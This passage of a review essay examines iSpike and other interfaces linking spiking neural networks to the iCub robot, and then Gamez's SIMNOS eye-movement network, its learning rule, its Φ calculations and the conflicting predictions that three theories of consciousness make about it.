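The buffer keeps the network supplied with input but doesn't reduce the delay in the visual data. At full resolution, joint signals would be up to date within about 20 milliseconds, while visual signals could be well over a second old. A network learning how its movements change what it sees would therefore receive the two badly out of sync. Lowering the resolution is a better solution, but a 50 × 50 image has only about a thirtieth of the original pixels, and the rate of 14.7 maps a second is for one colour pair. Several pairs would presumably divide that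 rate between them.

### The test of the whole system

The complete system was tested with a demonstration network built in SpikeStream and connected to the simulated iCub. The network had layers for motor output and joint angles, and a visual layer that received the red-green map. Activity in the motor layers moved the joints, and the movements produced appropriate patterns in the other layers.

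This shows that signals travelled around the whole loop. The paper gives no measurements of how accurately or quickly the robot moved, and the network had no task. On a physical robot, friction, motor delays and changing light would add difficulties.

### Other ways of connecting the iCub

Alexandros Bouganis and Murray Shanahan had already connected a spiking network to the iCub in 2010, and their network learned to control a robot arm after a period of random movements. *Proprioceptive Feedback through a Neuromorphic Muscle Spindle Model* (Vannucci, Falotico and Laschi, 2017) describes how Bouganis and Shanahan's interface divided each joint's range into bins with a neuron for each, and the neurons nearest the current angle fired fastest. This is close to iSpike's method for joints. iSpike added the retina model and packaged the conversion for use with other people's networks.

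Vannucci and colleagues class the Bouganis and Shanahan method as custom-made rather than biologically inspired. By that standard, iSpike's joint conversion is hardly more biological, although its developers wanted it to be as realistic as possible. Animals sense the position of their limbs mainly through muscle spindles, which respond to a muscle's length and how fast it is stretching, and the nervous system can adjust their sensitivity. iSpike's neurons receive only the joint angle. Vannucci and colleagues modelled the spindles themselves, including the signals that adjust them, and tested the model on simulated and physical robots. The extra detail matters most for modelling reflexes or the spinal cord. For a network that needs only the arm's position, the joint angle is simpler and probably sufficient.

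In 2014, Adams, Rast and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Real-World Neurorobotics* that both iSpike and the Bouganis and Shanahan system needed a host PC to run the network. They instead ran their network on SpiNNaker, a chip designed at Manchester to simulate spiking networks in real time on many small processors, and connected it to an iCub. The robot had to look at either a horizontal or a vertical object, depending on which one the experimenters had set as preferred.

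The system chose correctly in 14 of 20 runs. Random choices between two objects would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but not strong. Vision was again the weak point. Ordinary software picked out the objects and reduced the camera image to 16 × 16 black or white pixels before any spikes reached the chip. Adams and colleagues called this translation from camera frames "rather artificial".

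Event cameras largely remove the need to turn whole frames into spikes in software, because each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes. The iCub in *An On-chip Spiking Neural Network for Estimation of the Head Pose* has two of them and a link to Loihi, Intel's research chip for spiking networks. Joint sensors, however, still produce numbers. *Closed-loop spiking control on a neuromorphic processor implemented on the iCub* (2020) describes a spiking chip that turns the head of a simulated iCub. An ordinary processor still converts the joint readings into a population code and the chip's spikes into motor commands.

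### Who took up iSpike

Falotico, Vannucci and colleagues (2017) give the fullest criticism of iSpike in *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework*, which presents the Neurorobotics Platform, a rival web-based system for connecting simulated brains to simulated robots. They describe iSpike as a first approach to the problem, and object that it and similar tools are tied to particular robots and give users no framework for writing their own conversions. They suggest that this is why such tools are not common among roboticists or neuroscientists.

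The complaint about robots is partly fair, because Lazdins and colleagues expected iSpike to work with any robot that uses YARP and supplies data in the iCub's format, but they tested it only on the iCub. The complaint about conversions is stronger. The iSpike manual explains how to change the settings of existing channels but not how to write a new one, so a user with a different theory of the neural code would have to work from the C++ source. The Neurorobotics Platform lets users edit these conversions, and in one of its demonstrations a simulated iCub follows a target using a model of the retina.

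There is little sign that other groups adopted iSpike. ModelDB, a database of neural models, lists only one work that cites the 2011 workshop version of the paper by Lazdins and colleagues. In that 2014 work, Claudia Casellato and colleagues used a model of the cerebellum to control a real robot, but according to Vannucci and colleagues, Casellato's group converted the robot's signals with its own method.

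No known project used iSpike in 2025 or 2026, though people still build small robots with spiking networks. *Self-learning neuromorphic robot based on reward-driven Spiking Neural Network* (2025) describes a robotic goalkeeper that learns from a touch sensor's reward signal. The robot has an event camera, and its network runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer with its own connections for sensors and motors.

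## The SIMNOS eye-movement experiment and what it predicted about consciousness

In the main experiment run on SpikeStream, SIMNOS had to look at a red cube and avoid looking at a blue one. Gamez built a ten-layer network of 17,544 neurons and 698,625 connections for the task, and adjusted the layers' firing thresholds until the network behaved as he wanted. He chose the task to fit Aleksander's theory that a conscious system needs five mechanisms: depiction of a world "out there", imagination, attention, volition and emotion. Planning where to look next can involve a simple version of each. Metzinger has a longer list of requirements that overlaps with Aleksander's, but Gamez could not see how to build some of what Metzinger requires.

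### How the network chooses where to look

Nearly all the neurons deal with vision. The Vision Input layer has 8,192, half for red and half for blue, and each half covers the visual field in a 64 × 64 grid. These neurons send spikes to two layers of 4,096 each, Red Sensorimotor and Blue Sensorimotor. Motor Cortex has 400 neurons. Motor Integration has 25, one for each combination of five horizontal (pan) and five vertical (tilt) eye positions. Emotion and Inhibition also have 25 each, and three small layers carry commands to the eye.

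Movements begin in Motor Cortex, where random noise excites a fifth of the neurons at every step. Neighbouring neurons excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so activity settles into a cluster of two to four neurons. The cluster lasts for a while and then jumps elsewhere. It drives one or two neurons in Motor Integration, which set the eye's pan and tilt.

The Emotion and Inhibition layers act as a switch. Red input excites Emotion, whose neurons then keep each other firing and silence Inhibition. Blue input stops Emotion, which allows noise to activate Inhibition. Each Inhibition neuron has nearly 9,000 connections, mostly to Vision Input and Motor Output. Inhibition suppresses both of these layers, so the network can no longer process visual input or move the eye.

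But Motor Cortex keeps producing motor patterns, and copies of them still reach the sensorimotor layers, where each one triggers the red or blue visual pattern that the movement would bring into view. Gamez calls this "imagination". If the visual pattern is blue, Emotion stays inactive and the search continues. If it is red, Emotion starts firing, Inhibition stops firing, and the motor pattern, which is still active, reaches the eye.

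A recording of 904 one-millisecond steps shows the whole cycle. A red object came into view after 38 milliseconds, then drifted in and out. At 403 milliseconds a blue object appeared at the bottom left, and Inhibition became active soon after 420. The network "imagined" a blue patch at 645 milliseconds and a red one at 845. Emotion became active again, and by 866 milliseconds a red object had come into view at the top left.

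### Learning what each movement will show

A motor command takes time to move the eye and produce new visual spikes. Gamez therefore added an 11-step delay to the connections from Motor Integration to the sensorimotor layers, so that a copy of the command arrives at the same time as the resulting image.

Gamez took the learning rule from a 2006 paper by Brader and colleagues. When a spike arrives along a connection, the rule strengthens the connection by 0.01 if the receiving neuron's voltage is above 0.4, and weakens it by 0.01 otherwise. The voltage is likely to be above 0.4 if visual input is also exciting the neuron. Each neuron also has a running measure of its recent firing, modelled on the calcium level in a real cell. Its incoming connections can strengthen only if it has been fairly active, and weaken only if it has been quiet. Between these changes, connections stronger than 0.7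 drift towards 1 and weaker ones towards 0, which helps to preserve what the network has learned.

The connections start with a weight of 0.5, and a sensorimotor neuron needs 0.8 to fire. Before training, a single motor spike is too weak to fire any of these neurons, so it takes several in quick succession, which fire the whole layer. After training, one spike along a connection with a weight close to 1 is enough, and only the neurons that match the expected image respond.

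Training took 50,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time, with Inhibition disconnected so that it could not interrupt the flow of images. Gamez watched the connection strengths and judged that this was long enough for the network to learn most combinations of pan and tilt.

### Did imagination help?

To check what the network had learned, Gamez cut the connections from Vision Input to the sensorimotor layers, so that only motor signals could drive those layers. He compared their activity by eye with the real visual input. The match was reasonably close, but the imagined patches were often too large, and several sometimes appeared at once. Some appeared when the real cube was just out of view. He suspects that Motor Integration wavered between two positions during training, which would have made the associations less precise.

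To test behaviour, he then ran the untrained network for 100,000 steps with Emotion and Inhibition disabled, and recorded how many neurons fired in the red and blue halves of Vision Input. After training the network and reconnecting everything, he repeated the measurements. He did this five times, setting up the scene afresh each time in case his placing of the eye favoured one cube. He charts the results without giving numbers in the text, and describes the fall in blue activity as substantial.

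This doesn't show that imagining movements helped, because Inhibition silences the neurons whose activity Gamez was counting. When blue appears, the count soon drops and stays low until the network finds something red, even though the eye is still pointing at the blue cube. A network that blocked its vision for a few seconds and then moved at random might have scored well too. The experiment lacked a comparison run with the blocking in place but without any learned associations.

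Gamez recognises that if blue stood for something harmful, like the sun, the retina would burn while the network was deciding where to look. The network would need a reflex to turn the eye away, and he admits that such a reflex might do just as well without imagination. He expects imagination to do better when blue objects are common. If 20 of the 25 eye positions showed blue, for example, a random jump would land on blue four times out of five, while the imagination circuit could reject those positions without looking. He did not test a scene like this.

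The search was also slow because the network tried movements at random. It often needed more than 5,000 steps to find a red position among only 25. Gamez suggests that a future version could learn to map a desired colour to a movement that would produce it.

The experiment used very little of SIMNOS's body. Gamez locked the head and body in place and positioned the eye so it could see only one cube at a time. Only 10 of the 675 neurons in Motor Output had any role. The network received no signals from the joints or muscles.

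### Finding out what the neurons represent

To predict what the network might be conscious of, Gamez had to find out what its neurons represented. He treated the firing of each neuron as a separate mental state. Few neurons fire in normal use, so he fired a random fifth of Vision Input at every step, for about 10,000 steps. He then calculated the mutual information between each input neuron X and each internal neuron Y, which measures how much the state of one reveals about the other:

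I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here x and y are each 1 if the corresponding neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers all four combinations. If the neurons fire independently, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. If they fire together a fifth of the time and neither fires otherwise, the total is 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits, the most that was possible in this test. Gamez repeated the calculation for different time lags, and then did the same with noise in Motor Integration.

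Red and Blue Sensorimotor each shared close to 0.72 bits of mutual information with Vision Input. Their mutual information with Motor Integration peaked at a lag of 12 steps, which is the 11-step delay plus one step for processing. Mutual information alone doesn't establish causation, so this match with the known wiring is reassuring.

Emotion, however, shared no information above the cut-off of 0.1 with Vision Input, although red activates it. Gamez thinks this is because Emotion's neurons keep each other firing whatever the input. The method also compares neurons in pairs, so it can easily miss a response to their combined signals. Each Emotion neuron receives signals from about 2,000 red neurons and 2,000 blue ones, and no single one has much influence.

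### Measuring integration in a large network

Φ was much harder to calculate. Gamez estimated that an exhaustive search of this network would take about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ years. He and Newcombe instead devised a program that starts with one neuron, adds neurons connected to it, and keeps them if Φ rises. The group is complete when no addition raises Φ. To save time, Gamez limited the size of the groups and examined only some of the ways to divide each one. He also calculated Φ for some combinations of whole layers, up to 700 neurons. Even so, the 25 neurons of Inhibition alone took three and a half days.

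Gamez checked the method on eight-neuron examples from Tononi and Sporns, this time without skipping any divisions. It found all the groups with the highest Φ, along with several that should not have counted. He had no correct answer to check the full network's results against. Skipping divisions usually makes Φ too high, because the program may miss the weakest division.

The most integrated group he identified had 91 neurons and a Φ of 103. It contained all of Inhibition, most of Emotion and a few neurons from the visual and motor layers. Inhibition was central because its neurons have strong connections with each other and with much of the network; even on its own, it had a Φ of 77. Neurons in the visual layers typically belonged to groups of about 30 that also included neurons from Inhibition and had a Φ between 75 and 93. Motor Cortex had a Φ of only 17.9 on its own, despite its dense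 internal connections.

Even the choice of the 91-neuron group is uncertain. Some groups that the program grew from Motor Output reached a Φ of 129 before they exceeded the size limit, and the program discarded them. A longer search might have ranked a different group first.

### Three theories, three answers

Gamez turned each theory into a rule that a program could apply to every firing neuron. Tononi's theory required the neuron to belong to the group with the highest Φ. Gamez would also have accepted a separate group with at least half that Φ, but he found none. Aleksander's theory required the neuron to share information with both vision and eye movement, and the smaller of the two amounts set the degree of consciousness.

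Metzinger's minimal form of consciousness requires a unified model of the world, a sense of the present moment, and "transparency", meaning that the system doesn't recognise its model as a model. Gamez used Φ to measure unity. He treated feedback loops as the sign of a sense of the present because they preserve recent activity. He left out transparency because almost nothing is known about how brains produce it.

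| Theory | Where consciousness was possible | Predicted to be conscious in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Tononi | The 91-neuron group | Activity in Inhibition and Emotion |
| Aleksander | Red and Blue Sensorimotor | Red at the top left, and occasional imagined blue |
| Metzinger | Almost the whole network | Almost all activity, including vision and movement |

The theories also differed on whether the network made conscious decisions. Tononi's theory implied that unconscious parts of the network would normally choose the movement and carry it out. Aleksander's implied that the network would choose unconsciously and then act consciously, but could not distinguish imagined colours from real ones. Only Metzinger's theory implied that the network consciously planned its movements.

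Tononi's and Metzinger's predictions used the same Φ calculations. They differ so much because Tononi's theory allows only the group with the highest Φ to be conscious when groups overlap. One group that included Eye Pan neurons was excluded because its Φ was 102 and the highest was 103. Gamez finds this rule somewhat arbitrary, and his approximations could easily have reversed the order of the two groups. Aleksander's theory doesn't use Φ and depends on what the neurons respond to, so it predicted consciousness in entirely different layers.

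Some of the disagreement comes from Gamez's own rules, since Aleksander and Metzinger describe their theories mostly in words. If he had also applied Metzinger's requirement that conscious states can occur offline, the prediction from Metzinger's theory would have excluded Vision Input and Motor Output. The prediction from Tononi's theory that the network was conscious of nothing in particular also depends on the test that compared neurons in pairs. If Emotion represents red in a way that the test missed, some of the predicted experience would be of red.

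Gamez could not use any of the theories to determine how much consciousness the network had. Tononi treats Φ as an absolute amount, but as far as Gamez knew, nobody had measured it in a waking human brain, so a value of 103 might correspond to 5 per cent of human consciousness or to a billionth of it. Nobody knew how much mutual information Aleksander's depiction requires, either. Gamez wanted a human reference value, like the platinum bar that once defined the metre. This may not be enough, because Anil Seth and colleagues had shown in 2006 that Φ can depend on the units used to measure the system.

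Two years after the thesis, Gamez published predictions based on Φ in *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states* (*Consciousness and Cognition*, 2010).

### Could a simulated network be conscious?

All these predictions are about 17,544 simulated neurons. The physical system was a pair of ordinary computers, whose circuits work nothing like brain cells. Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, and asks why consciousness should be different. One possible answer is that consciousness is more like arithmetic than milk, since a simulated calculator produces actual sums.

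In the thesis, Gamez left the question open because he thought no experiment could show whether a system's material matters. Instead, he devised a scale of how brain-like a system is, meant to capture people's intuitions about which machines might be conscious. The network scored 0.43 and ranked 111th out of 192 possible positions. Yet he concluded that he could "lay reasonable claim to have created an extremely limited form of consciousness". This claim is too strong, because he had designed the network to satisfy one of the three theories, the theories predicted consciousness in different parts of it, and it could not produce any reports that would test them.

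Ten years later, in *Human and Machine Consciousness* (2018), Gamez argued that a brain simulation on a digital computer is extremely unlikely to have experiences. He rejected the idea that information alone can make something conscious, because the information a system contains depends on how someone reads it. In his example, a row of voltages in a computer's memory spells "red" if a reader counts everything above 0.75 volts as a 1 and applies the standard code for letters. With a threshold of 0.55 volts and a different code, the same voltages spell "blue". He argued that, with a suitable code, someone could read any pattern from an unconscious brain as well as from a conscious one, so the pattern can't be what makes one of them conscious.

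He makes a similar argument about computation. If an astronomer used the solar system to find out when the planets will line up, by waiting for it to happen, the solar system would be a computer. But the planets would move the same way if nobody used them. By this reasoning, even a calculator counts as adding only because people use it to add.

Gamez concludes that consciousness must depend on patterns in particular materials, such as neurons or electromagnetic fields. He suggests reinterpreting Tononi's theory as a claim about firing patterns in biological neurons, which would not apply to the same patterns in another material. Under that interpretation, the Φ of 103 gives no reason to think the computers running the eye-movement network were conscious. He now describes the thesis and the 2010 article as preliminary experiments that illustrate a method. Tononi has reached a similar view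 of digital computers for a different reason. In later versions of his theory, Φ is a property of the physical hardware, and an ordinary computer has very little of it, whatever it simulates.

The argument about codes is weaker than it looks, because it allows codes invented after the event. Gamez concedes that these usually can't be worked out in advance. A defender of simulated consciousness could require the code to be fixed beforehand and to still work if the inputs changed. SpikeStream meets this standard, because if a different spike arrives, the later spikes change as the neuron model requires. Gamez replies that nobody has a convincing definition of when a physical system carries out a computation. That is a real gap, but it doesn't show that no definition is possible.

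Gamez also does not claim to have ruled out conscious computers. Researchers can test a theory of consciousness only on subjects whose reports they trust, which for now means mainly adult humans. Some pattern in silicon might also produce experience, and he accepts that no experiment on human brains would reveal it.
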